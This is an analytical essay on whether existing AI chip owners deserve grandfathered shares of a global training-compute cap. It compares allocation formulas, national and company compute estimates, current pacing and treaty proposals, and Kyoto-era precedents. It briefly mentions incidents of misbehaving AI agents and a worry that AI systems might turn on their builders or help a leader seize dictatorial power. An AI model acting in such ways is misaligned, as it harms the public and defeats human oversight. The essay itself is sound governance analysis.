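# Grandfathering existing AI compute under a global training cap, and the legitimate-expectations defense

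## What would grandfathering AI compute mean, and who would gain from it?

When governments limit an activity that used to be open to anyone, they can grandfather existing participants by giving each a right to continue in proportion to what it already did or had. For AI, the limited resource would be compute, meaning the computing work that trains and runs AI models, or the capacity of chips to do it. Suppose states agreed on a training cap, a limit on the total compute that may go into training AI models in a given period. Each state or firm would then need an allowance, a right to use a stated amount of compute for training. Under grandfathering, a party with a tenth of the world's AI chips would get a tenth of the cap.

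No global training cap exists, but calls for a slower pace have grown louder. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made such calls after a run of incidents with misbehaving AI agents. If states agreed on a cap, chip owners would have an obvious argument for a share that matches their holdings. They bought their hardware when nobody limited how much training they did, and they planned on that continuing. An expectation about one's future treatment is legitimate if others have a moral or legal duty to take it into account, and this may be such an expectation. Philosophers have argued at length over the same sort of claim for greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody seems to have published a moral defense of grandfathering AI compute specifically. Judging the owners' case therefore requires working out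 which arguments about emissions also apply to chips.

### Chips, training and the cap

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Developers run them in large fleets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a public dataset from a research group that tracks compute, distinguishes between fleets' use for research, for training, and for running the finished models behind products.

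Training produces a model. A model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with no useful values. Chips feed it text or other data, compare its output with a target, adjust the numbers slightly to bring the output closer, and repeat this a huge number of times. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file and computing a reply to a request. One reply takes very little computation, but a company with many customers has to produce replies continuously.

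Developers can use the same chips for inference and R&D, and they move them between the two. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share had gone to R&D, and most of that R&D compute was used for research and experiments rather than the final training runs for its models. A cap on final training runs alone would therefore leave most of a lab's R&D unrestricted, while a cap that also covered experiments would restrict much more of it. States would have to agree on which of these uses the cap covers before an allowance meant anything.

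They would also need a unit, since one maker's chip may do several times the work of another's. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A lab with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at once. The conversion is rough because it uses a single specification, and Epoch AI cautions that chips differ in their strengths and weaknesses.

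A binding cap, meaning one below what all parties together would like to use, makes allocation unavoidable, because each extra unit of training for one party is a unit that another cannot have. Without a cap, a firm that wants to train more can buy or rent more chips. This may raise the price for others, but nobody has to approve it. If states set a cap but left the shares unsettled, the fastest and best-equipped developers would start training first each year and use it up. That too is an allocation, and probably a worse one than most that states might choose on purpose.

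### Keeping chips, using them, and getting a share of training

A company that owns a million H100-equivalents when a cap takes effect will want its position protected. But "protection" can mean several things, and an argument for one may not support another.

The company may want three things, and only the third is grandfathering. The first is to keep its chips, which is a property claim against their seizure, destruction or forced sale. The second is to go on using them for work that does not count as training, such as answering customers' requests, ranking advertisements or screening models' output for abuse. The third is a training allowance in proportion to its holdings, so that if it has one-sixteenth of the world's compute, it may do one-sixteenth of the world's permitted training.

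A state can let a company keep its chips and use them for other purposes without granting it a matching share of the training cap. Parrack's idea of pacing is roughly similar. Labs would run frontier R&D below full speed, for instance under a cap on R&D compute, and would continue to deploy AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives figures for a hypothetical company. R&D that makes models more capable falls from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Work on safeguards and other research also grows. The company keeps all its chips and leaves no more of them idle than before.

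Fuel rationing is a fair comparison. When a government starts to ration diesel, a trucking firm with a hundred trucks can keep all of them. How much diesel it receives is a separate decision, and owning the trucks does not settle it. The government might still have good reason to allocate diesel by the number of trucks each firm has, but it would need a justification other than ownership.

A firm or country could also hold an allowance without owning chips, because an allowance is a permission that can be used on rented hardware. A firm might sell all its chips the week after states fixed the shares and still hold a large right to train. A country with no chips could receive an allowance and use it in someone else's data center.

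The demands are not quite so separate in financial terms. A chip that is no longer allowed to be used for training could be worth less to its owner, and how much less depends on how many customers are waiting for inference. Defenders of a matching share of the cap can point to that loss. The loss is a reason to help the owner, but a larger share of the cap is only one way to do so.

### The formula and its rivals

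Let *C* be the cap, *h* the party's own holdings and *H* the holdings of everyone together. Grandfathering gives the party an allowance of

**A = C × h/H**

An owner of one million H100-equivalents in a world with 16 million would receive 6.25 percent of the cap. Holdings are measured in operations per second and the cap in total operations over a period, but the units don't need to match because the formula uses only the owner's share of world holdings, *h/H*. The owner can be a state or a firm. Allocation among states can also follow a different rule from allocation within them. For example, states might divide the cap among themselves by grandfathering, and each might then auction its share at home.

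Every owner gets the same allowance per unit of hardware, *C/H*, so the rule looks even-handed among owners. If the cap is half of what the world's chips could do, each owner may train with the equivalent of half its chips, and a firm with three times as many chips as its competitor may still do three times as much training. A party with no chips has *h* = 0 and gets nothing, however high the cap. Incumbents are those with large holdings on the base date, the day or period on which states count holdings. Latecomers are those with small holdings or none, and the formula includes no term for their need, population or plans.

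The equal-shares rule allocates allowances by population rather than by existing holdings. If *p* is a country's population and *P* the world's, the country receives *C × p/P*. Under an auction, an authority sells allowances to the highest bidders, and the proceeds go wherever states have agreed to send them. Rich incumbents might well end up with most of the cap, but they would have to pay for allowances that grandfathering would give them for free.

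It is also possible to mix. A hybrid puts a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on holdings and the remainder on population:

**A = C × [w × h/H + (1 − w) × p/P]**

Setting *w* = 1 gives grandfathering, and *w* = 0 gives equal shares. Values in between represent the view that existing holdings count partially.

For greenhouse gases, *h* would measure past use, since nobody owns a stock of future emissions in the way that a company owns a data center. For AI, states could count either the chips a party owns or the training it has done, and the choice affects who gains. Epoch AI lists three broad uses to which the largest technology companies put their AI chips: renting them to others, supplying their own AI labs, and powering products such as search and advertising. It cannot tell which of the three is largest. If states count chips, a company gets a training allowance even for hardware it has used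 only to choose advertisements. That allowance is hard to defend by appealing to an established practice of training, though an appeal to money already spent fits better.

### Which countries hold the compute

Every recent estimate puts the United States first, and by a lot. The estimates disagree about how far ahead it is.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites Epoch AI's figure that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The paper also reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs with Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Such counts include only facilities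 that someone has found and measured. Epoch AI's newer map of large data centers still covers a minority of the world's AI compute, so much of it has no confirmed location.

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives similar figures for 2025–26, credited to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent, the European Union under 5 percent and everyone else 5 percent.

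The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes a more lopsided split for 2026, with 87 percent of global AI compute in the United States, 11 percent in China and about 2 percent in the rest of the world. These figures are forecasting assumptions, not a count of machines. They appear in a May 2026 draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The draft accepts the Chinese figure but rejects the American one because it places nearly all Western compute in the United States. Using its own list of existing and announced European data centers, the draft puts Europe alone at around 5 percent. The later version of the forecast keeps the 5 percent for Europe and drops the 87-11-2 split.

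According to a footnote in both versions, China has about 11.5 percent of global AI compute measured by the chips' electric power, but only around 5 percent measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 uses power because energy planners think in gigawatts, which is sensible for that purpose. If *h* were written into a treaty, however, using power rather than H100-equivalents would more than double China's grandfathered allowance, so Chinese negotiators would presumably argue for it.

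In October 2026, Parrack put the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one. The AI Futures Project's split implies roughly eight to one, and MUFG's figures imply five to one. Parrack also puts a leading American lab's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. The split between the two countries' leading labs would therefore look less lopsided if a scheme gave allowances directly to labs rather than to states.

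Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September 2026 that the United States has 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent, a ratio of barely more than two to one (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). "Computing capacity" seems to include far more than the specialized AI chips that Epoch AI counts, so Wu's figures are a poor guide to who can train a leading model. But they do show how much room there is for plausible disputes over what to count as total computing capacity.

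### Location, owner, user

Setting national shares also requires choosing how to assign chips to countries. A data center in Malaysia could be owned by an American cloud company and rented by a Chinese developer. Its chips would be Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. Epoch AI describes it as fairly common for the big American companies to build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent cloud compute offshore. Unless the states agreed on one test, three governments could each claim an allowance for the same machines.

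Counting chips by location rather than ownership makes little difference for China at present, since most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. It makes a large difference for the Western part of the world's stock. American-owned chips in Europe count as European by location and American by ownership, which may explain some of the gap between the estimates above. A location test would also let a country become an incumbent by providing land and power for hardware that others own. The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 gigawatts of AI data centers. On Europe 2031's figures, the announced gigawatt-scale projects there and in Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, more than Europe expects to have in 2031.

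A few firms own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI infers chip sales from the makers' earnings and analysts' reports, then assigns the chips to buyers. A treaty would have to close several gaps in this method. The Chinese total omits smuggled chips. A sale counts when the maker delivers the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, so the chips may not run in a data center until weeks or months later. Epoch AI also attributes ownership informally, though some data centers belong to joint ventures and others serve as collateral for loans. That is fine for research, but a lawyer dividing a cap would want to know who legally owns the chips.

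The firms that train the best-known models are mostly not on that list. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate, for December 2025, of the compute that five leading developers had at their disposal:

| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
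| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Presumably Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

These estimates are based on power capacity, financial filings and knowledge of particular sites. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their fleets. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents and assumes that about 16 million of them were in operation. The five developers therefore used roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's AI compute, including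 inference.

Each firm's share of the cap depends on what *h* measures. If *h* means chips owned, the five big technology companies would take 71 percent of the cap, and OpenAI, which uses perhaps a tenth of the world's working compute, would get almost nothing. It would then depend on its cloud providers for permission to train as well as for machines. If *h* means compute used, OpenAI would receive that share of the cap directly, and its cloud providers would lose the same amount. The choice also affects the moral argument, because a cloud company that buys chips to rent out expects rent, while its customer expects to train. An appeal to expectations may therefore favor a different firm than an appeal to property does, which the phrase "existing owners" obscures.

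These figures date quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million the year after that, roughly a seventeenfold rise in two years. Moving the base date by a year could therefore change a firm's share severalfold, even before accounting for any buyers that export controls kept out of the market in the meantime.

### A cap of 100 units

A small example makes the stakes between countries easier to see. Let the cap be 100 units of training compute a year, and take the AI Futures Project's 87-11-2 split as the holdings. The United States has a little over 4 percent of the world's people, China about 17 percent, and everyone else about 79. The three rules then give these allowances, in rounded units:

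| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering (*w* = 1) | 87 | 11 | 2 |
| Even hybrid (*w* = ½) | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| Equal shares per person (*w* = 0) | 4 | 17 | 79 |

Moving from equal shares to grandfathering transfers 83 units to the United States, 77 of them from countries other than China. Under grandfathering, the United States' allowance per person is more than 30 times China's and more than 800 times that of the rest of the world.

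In this example, China would get 11 units under grandfathering and 17 under equality, even though people usually describe it as the other great AI power. On the H100-equivalent count, grandfathering would give it only about 5. China would gain from grandfathering only if Wu's figure of 21 percent were used. A Chinese government that believed Epoch AI's numbers would therefore have an interest in arguing for allocation by population, but it might prefer to argue for allocation by holdings if it could get Wu's measure accepted.

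If holdings are given weight *w*, the United States gets 4 + 83*w* units, China gets 17 − 6*w*, and all other countries together get 79 − 77*w*. Each additional tenth of weight on holdings gives the United States about 8 more units and reduces China's allocation by less than one. The United States and the other countries as a group get equal amounts when *w* is about 0.47, so the even hybrid (*w* = 0.5) leaves the United States slightly ahead.

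With MUFG's figures in place of the 87-11-2 split, the even hybrid gives the United States about 40 units, China 16 and the others 45, so the others come first instead of the United States. The contrast between the pure rules changes little, because an American compute share of 75 percent is nearly as far from the country's 4 percent share of population as 87 percent is. The example is therefore safe to use in arguments that depend only on the gap between holdings and population, but not in those that depend on who comes first under a compromise.

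The effect of the initial allocation also depends on whether parties may sell their allowances. Suppose they may, and that American labs would outbid everyone else and end up with 87 units under any allocation. Under grandfathering, they pay nobody. Under equal shares, they buy 83 units from China and from the countries that started with the other 79. In an auction, they buy all 87 from the authority. The same training happens in each case, and the rule only determines how much the labs pay and to whom. The sums could be very large at the prices developers now pay for compute. If states forbid sales, perhaps because they regard training capacity as a military matter, the starting shares are final, and a country with 2 units cannot buy more.

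## How do current proposals for limiting AI treat those who already own chips?

Most proposals for limiting AI are about safety and contain little about who deserves what, but any limit burdens some chip owners more than others. Some proposals amount to grandfathering without using the term, and others protect incumbents by means other than a training allowance.

### One ceiling for every training run

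The simplest design gives everyone the same ceiling on the size of a single training run, usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give numbers set ceilings ranging from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP, the figure in proposals by Miotti and Aguirre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the lowest cap. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither.

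An H100 working at half its peak 8-bit rate does about 10^15 operations a second. A training run using 50,000 of them would therefore reach the ceiling and have to stop in under six hours, and a run using a million would do so in about 17 minutes. The firm with a million chips would lose their main advantage in training, which is the ability to build a bigger model than its competitor. It could still do twenty times as many runs of the permitted size, if the authorities approved them all. A per-run ceiling therefore does not cap total training compute, and it involves no allowances to divide among firms.

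Under one proposal, owners would lose much of their control over their existing chips. Governments would find the chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. They would then move the chips to monitored facilities and check whether each was running an existing model or training a new one. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the proposal's threshold for regulating hardware as the processing speed of just 16 H100s. At half their peak rate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold leaves little room for a secret training run. It also means that practically every data center owner would be supervised, and that owning more chips would bring no greater right to train.

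Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively, or roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate. A speed limit is harder on incumbents than a ceiling on training runs, because only incumbents have clusters large enough to exceed it.

Incumbents keep one advantage under the MIRI agreement, which comes from their models rather than their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both well over the ceiling. The agreement would let people keep using current AI, so the start of the ban would work like a base date for models, though not for chips. A company that had trained a large model before the ban began could continue to sell access to it, while a latecomer could not lawfully train an equivalent. Latecomers could still use DeepSeek-R1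 and gpt-oss-120B, which are free to download, unlike the leading American models.

The United States and China, the two largest holders of chips, would also have the most say, as the only initial members of the Executive Council governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' power rather than by claiming that they have earned it. They also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

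### A percentage of each company's own compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed limits that depend directly on a company's size. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require each AI company to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including work on more capable models. In their November proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a year.

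Consider a large firm with a million H100-equivalents and a small one with 50,000:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Capabilities work under a 15% cap | 150,000 | 7,500 |
| Capabilities work if only 5% remains | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The large firm has twenty times as much compute as the small one, so either cap allows it twenty times as much capabilities work. At 5 percent, it can still use as much compute for capabilities work as the small firm has in total.

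Letting every firm use the same fraction *p* of its compute is grandfathering. A firm with compute *h* gets an allowance of *A = p × h*, and all firms together may use *C = p × H*, where *H* is their total compute. Substituting *p = C/H* gives *A = C × h/H*, which is the grandfathering formula. An equal percentage looks neutral, but it exactly preserves each firm's existing share of compute, even if nobody appeals to past investment or expectations to justify it.

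A percentage cap differs from a treaty with a fixed base date in two ways. First, *h* is a company's current compute, so a latecomer can raise its allowance by acquiring more. Second, the total is not fixed. If every firm doubles its fleet, capabilities work doubles too, and regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold it steady. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of such rules, allows for shares that change when AI reaches an observable milestone. But the rules it studies change only how owners use their chips, not the installed stock.

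The moving date helps latecomers less than it might seem to. Under a 15 percent cap, a firm that wants one more H100-equivalent for capabilities work has to acquire nearly seven and find another use for the rest. A company with hundreds of millions of users can use those extra chips to answer requests, but a new laboratory with no product may have to leave them idle. Under a rule reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers, that laboratory could not lawfully operate without customers or an exemption. The same percentage could therefore be stricter for latecomers than for incumbents. Limiting the rule to frontier companies would avoid this, and Larsen and Dean include an appendix on how to do so.

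Incumbents would still lose out under a cap, even if they could use their research compute to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that a developer that keeps compute in research when customers would pay for more inference must value the research above the lost revenue. Moving that compute to inference would therefore bring in less than the developer thought the research was worth.

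The percentage applies to the compute a company uses, whoever owns it. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, convert the different chips to a common unit, classify the jobs, and publish the resulting shares for an auditor to check. The allowance for the chips OpenAI rents would therefore go to OpenAI rather than to the cloud companies that own them. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a firm's compute, the margin of error for the large firm in the table is bigger than the small firm's whole fleet.

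These proposals don't seem to be meant as theories of fair shares. Lifland (2026) justifies the audits in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* by arguing that almost any slowdown would be easy to evade without them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) likewise proposes moving resources from risky automated AI research to uses such as inference and new applications once the research crosses a threshold. A rule that reallocates compute within each company does not address how to divide it between companies, so the existing division stays in place by default.

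A percentage cap removes the advantage of size when the percentage is zero (*p* = 0), because every firm's allowance is then zero. Lifland and colleagues' first option, a temporary pause, is such a case. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

### Permits for new chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, and companies must buy permits for what they build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the central rule that permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". The state then pays the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

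Companies would compete for permits at auction, so an incumbent would get nothing for free when it expanded, and a latecomer with enough money could outbid it. But the permits are for building, so they do not apply to chips that companies already have. If a permit for one H100-equivalent costs $10,000, an existing chip that does the same work becomes worth up to $10,000 more, because a competitor must now pay extra to get one. Owners would get this gain on the day the scheme began, even without an explicit provision for them.

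Existing chip owners' advantage might not last long. If the world's compute doubled every year, chips from before the deal would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, even if none wore out. But ownership of capital in general could stay as concentrated as before. In the model used by Growiec and colleagues, permits and a dividend make incomes more equal but leave the distribution of capital unchanged.

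Plan A is much less clear about how to divide capacity between countries. In the passage that Growiec and colleagues quote, countries agree to cap their own totals and then use the market to allocate capacity between companies, but there is no formula for how large one country's total should be compared with another's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, discussed it in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). According to their summary, nations would limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute.

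If this meant the same maximum growth rate for each country's compute, it would preserve the existing ratios. Holdings of 87, 11 and 2 would become 174, 22 and 4 after a year in which everyone built the maximum. Even if the United States built nothing, China would need about three years of doubling to catch up, and the rest of the world between five and six. Auctioning permits within each country would not change that unless companies could trade them across borders.

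The plan nevertheless aims to help latecomers by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Kokotajlo expects this to happen because progress would slow and companies would publish their AI research. Latecomers would then catch up in knowledge, whether or not they caught up in chips. He also wants countries to be able to destroy the data centers built after the deal if it breaks down, so that a renewed race would begin from roughly the old position. Because chips from before the deal would survive, the leading country would keep its old advantage as insurance, even if its share had fallen in the meantime.

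### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) comes closest to explicitly discussing grandfathering for AI. Its proposal limits inference rather than training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all development would be unrealistic and would harm leading research. They want to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. A regulator would give companies free allowances each year, and they could sell or save any they did not need.

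They describe two methods used in carbon markets. In grandfathering, a company receives its historical emissions times a factor below one. In benchmarking, which they prefer, its allowance is

**A = O × B × C**

For AI, *O* is the number of operations a company performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an "assistance factor". The regulator can set *C* at 1 for everyone, or lower it for a company that breaks the rules or acts as a monopolist.

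Unlike grandfathering, benchmarking rewards efficiency, but it also gives larger companies more because *O* measures how much computing they already do. If *C* is 1 and a company needs *E* units of power per operation, its allowance covers *O × B/E* operations. A company exactly at the benchmark can therefore continue computing at its current level. A start-up that does one unit of computing at half the benchmark power per operation could double its computing or sell the surplus allowance. Even if it doubled, it would do only a fiftieth as much computing as an incumbent at the benchmark that does a hundred units.

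Bornstein and Bedi defend unequal allowances partly as a matter of fairness. They argue that if OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, received the same number of allowances as a small company such as Harvey AI, it might have to serve fewer people and would lose revenue.

Their own mathematics doesn't support the part about serving fewer people. In the model, a company chooses how many operations *x* to perform and how many allowances *y* to sell, with a negative *y* meaning that it buys. Its utility is −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax* + *by*, where *k* describes how quickly more computing improves performance, *a* is the cost of an operation and *b* is the price of an allowance for one. The company may not use and sell more than its allocation *F*, so *x* + *y* ≤ *F*. The best choice is

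**x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))**

and *F* does not appear in it. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company performs about 7.1 operations whatever it receives. If *F* is 10, it sells 2.9 allowances. If *F* is 2, it buys 5.1. Cutting the allocation from 10 to 2 costs the company 0.08 in utility, the price of eight allowances, and the number of users it can serve stays the same. In this model, an equal division would cost OpenAI money and would not force it to turn anyone away.

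A real market might work less smoothly, and a company that could not find enough allowances would have to cut back. Even so, the argument is about current customers, so it applies poorly to a training cap, which would leave a company free to serve its existing users with the models it has. The other reason Bornstein and Bedi give for free allowances is that companies would otherwise move to countries without a cap, but under a global cap there would be no such countries.

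This brief appeal to OpenAI's users seems to be the closest anyone has come to a moral defense of grandfathering AI compute. *LLM Harms* (2025) reports that some antitrust scholars favor "compute quotas" for the opposite purpose, to curb monopoly. These quotas would be modeled on the limits that telecoms regulators place on how much radio spectrum one company may hold, and would take from the largest holders first. The same survey reports that Africa has under 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

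### A quota for each country

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that briefly gave the United States a system of national quotas for advanced AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, in the first tier, could import the chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, in the third, could import essentially none. Most of the world was in the second tier, where the default quota was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 through 2027. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and companies that met security conditions could obtain more.

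The quotas were set by tier, and a country's tier depended on how far the American government trusted it, not on its existing chips or its population. India and Singapore were both in the second tier and had the same default quota, which gave Singapore more than 200 times as much per person. The effect on incumbents was still similar to grandfathering, because the rule limited new exports and left existing fleets alone. The United States, which had by far the largest fleet, was under no quota.

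Some defenders of the rule argued that it would affect few countries, since most AI data centers were already in the United States and other first-tier countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, replies that this greatly understates the harm. Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also built their AI plans around getting more compute. A country with little compute today could still lose a lot from a limit if it has only started to build what it planned. If an incumbent's disappointed plans count in its favor, Malaysia's presumably do too.

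The framework also let an approved American cloud company place up to 7 percent of its AI compute in any one second-tier country, and required it to keep at least half in the United States. Because these limits were percentages, a company that had more compute could build more in Malaysia or India. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

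### Limits on what AI can do

States could also limit the capability of AI instead of the compute that goes into it. Such a rule would not depend on chip holdings, but they would still affect the outcome. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Every company would face the same delay, but a company that had the best model nine months ago could use that one, while a weaker competitor would have to use its own older model or pay for access to someone else's. A company with more chips could also run more copies.

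Their fourth option, which they consider ideal if governments could carry it out well, is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government might, for example, require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1 percent per month. Owning many chips would count against a company if it made the company more dangerous, and a company that found a safer method could do more with the same chips.

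However, an equal limit for each company does not cap the total risk. Five companies at the maximum would together create a risk of nearly 5 percent a month if their risks were independent, and a sixth would add to it. If the government wanted to hold the total at 1 percent, it would have to divide that among the companies. Existing companies could then ask for larger shares because they were there first. Limiting capability or risk therefore avoids the dispute over chips only if nobody has to divide a fixed total.

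### What each side could refuse

A treaty does not bind a country that stays out of it. Large holders can therefore argue, without any theory of fairness, that they will not sign unless they get a share that matches their holdings. In the 100-unit example, moving from grandfathering to equal shares per person would cut the American allowance from 87 units to 4. An American government might prefer no treaty, which would leave the rest of the world without a cap.

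Companies could resist too. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats the United States as though a president could order the change alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, courts would hear their property and constitutional claims, and the Senate would have to consent to a formal treaty. These companies would therefore have several chances to block or weaken a cap before any other country had to respond.

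China has a reason to refuse a grandfathered cap with a fixed base date, because it would stay at 11 units to the American 87 for as long as the treaty lasted. A formula based on both holdings and population would give the two countries equal shares only if holdings had a weight of about 0.15. Each would then get about 16 units, so no version of the formula could give China parity and also leave the United States with half the cap. A treaty might resolve this conflict by starting near existing shares and moving away from them on a fixed schedule, since a government that would not accept second place permanently may accept it for five years.

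It is also uncertain how much China would want a deal. A critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. As a rising power, China might not think it needs such an intrusive agreement. A reply from the plan's side concedes that this would weaken the case for Chinese participation, but adds that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up.

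That is plausible, and it also shows why bargaining strength is a poor guide to what anyone deserves. Suppose new forecasts convinced both governments that China would soon overtake the United States. The American government would have more reason to compromise and could not demand as much. Its companies would still own the same chips, bought with the same money and for the same purposes. If the companies deserved a share because of those purchases, a forecast could not change its size.

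Fear of AI itself might also lead a government to accept much less than a matching share, because it would want the cap for its own protection. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to nuclear agreements in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal, but thinks the leader has more to fear from its own AI than it had from its own warheads. AI systems might turn on the people who built them or help a president take dictatorial power. A government that dismissed these dangers could demand a larger share, though it would be odd if ignoring a risk made a country more deserving.

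Force would also affect how existing owners are treated. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or by imposing economic sanctions where offers failed. A smaller country that had bought its chips as honestly as any American company would be in a far worse position to insist on a share, because others could punish it for refusing to join. Power would similarly affect disputes within Plan A, where a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would settle which training practices to ban.

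China's refusal, like America's, shows what it would take to get its signature, but not what share it is owed. Both countries can threaten to stay out while demanding incompatible shares. If a cap prevented a catastrophe, other countries might be right to offer China or America a larger allowance in return for signing, much as a developer may pay extra to the last homeowner on a street. Once they had signed, they would owe that allowance because they had promised it. Before then, an incumbent that claims it is already owed the share needs an argument about how it came to hold the chips or what it was entitled to expect.

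## What happened when earlier limits were shared out by existing use or stocks?

Governments have several times divided a limited total according to what each party already used or owned. Well-documented examples include limits on emissions, fish catches and battleships, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies a related rule to who may have nuclear weapons at all. These arrangements have lasted from five years to more than fifty. Large holders sometimes refused shares that favored them, and where shares had a market price, holders often gained much more than the limit cost them.

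### National emissions and the year 1990

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The usual base year was 1990, and a country's allowance for the whole period was

**A = 5 × q × E**

where *E* is its emissions in 1990 and *q* a percentage that negotiators set for it. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a *q* of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. The European Union's *q* was 92 percent, the United States' 93, Japan's and Canada's 94, and Russia's and Ukraine's 100. Norway, Australia and Iceland bargained their way up to 101, 108 and 110. Because the percentages were so close together, past emissions accounted for most of the difference between countries. The treaty offered the United States more than twice as much per person as Japan.

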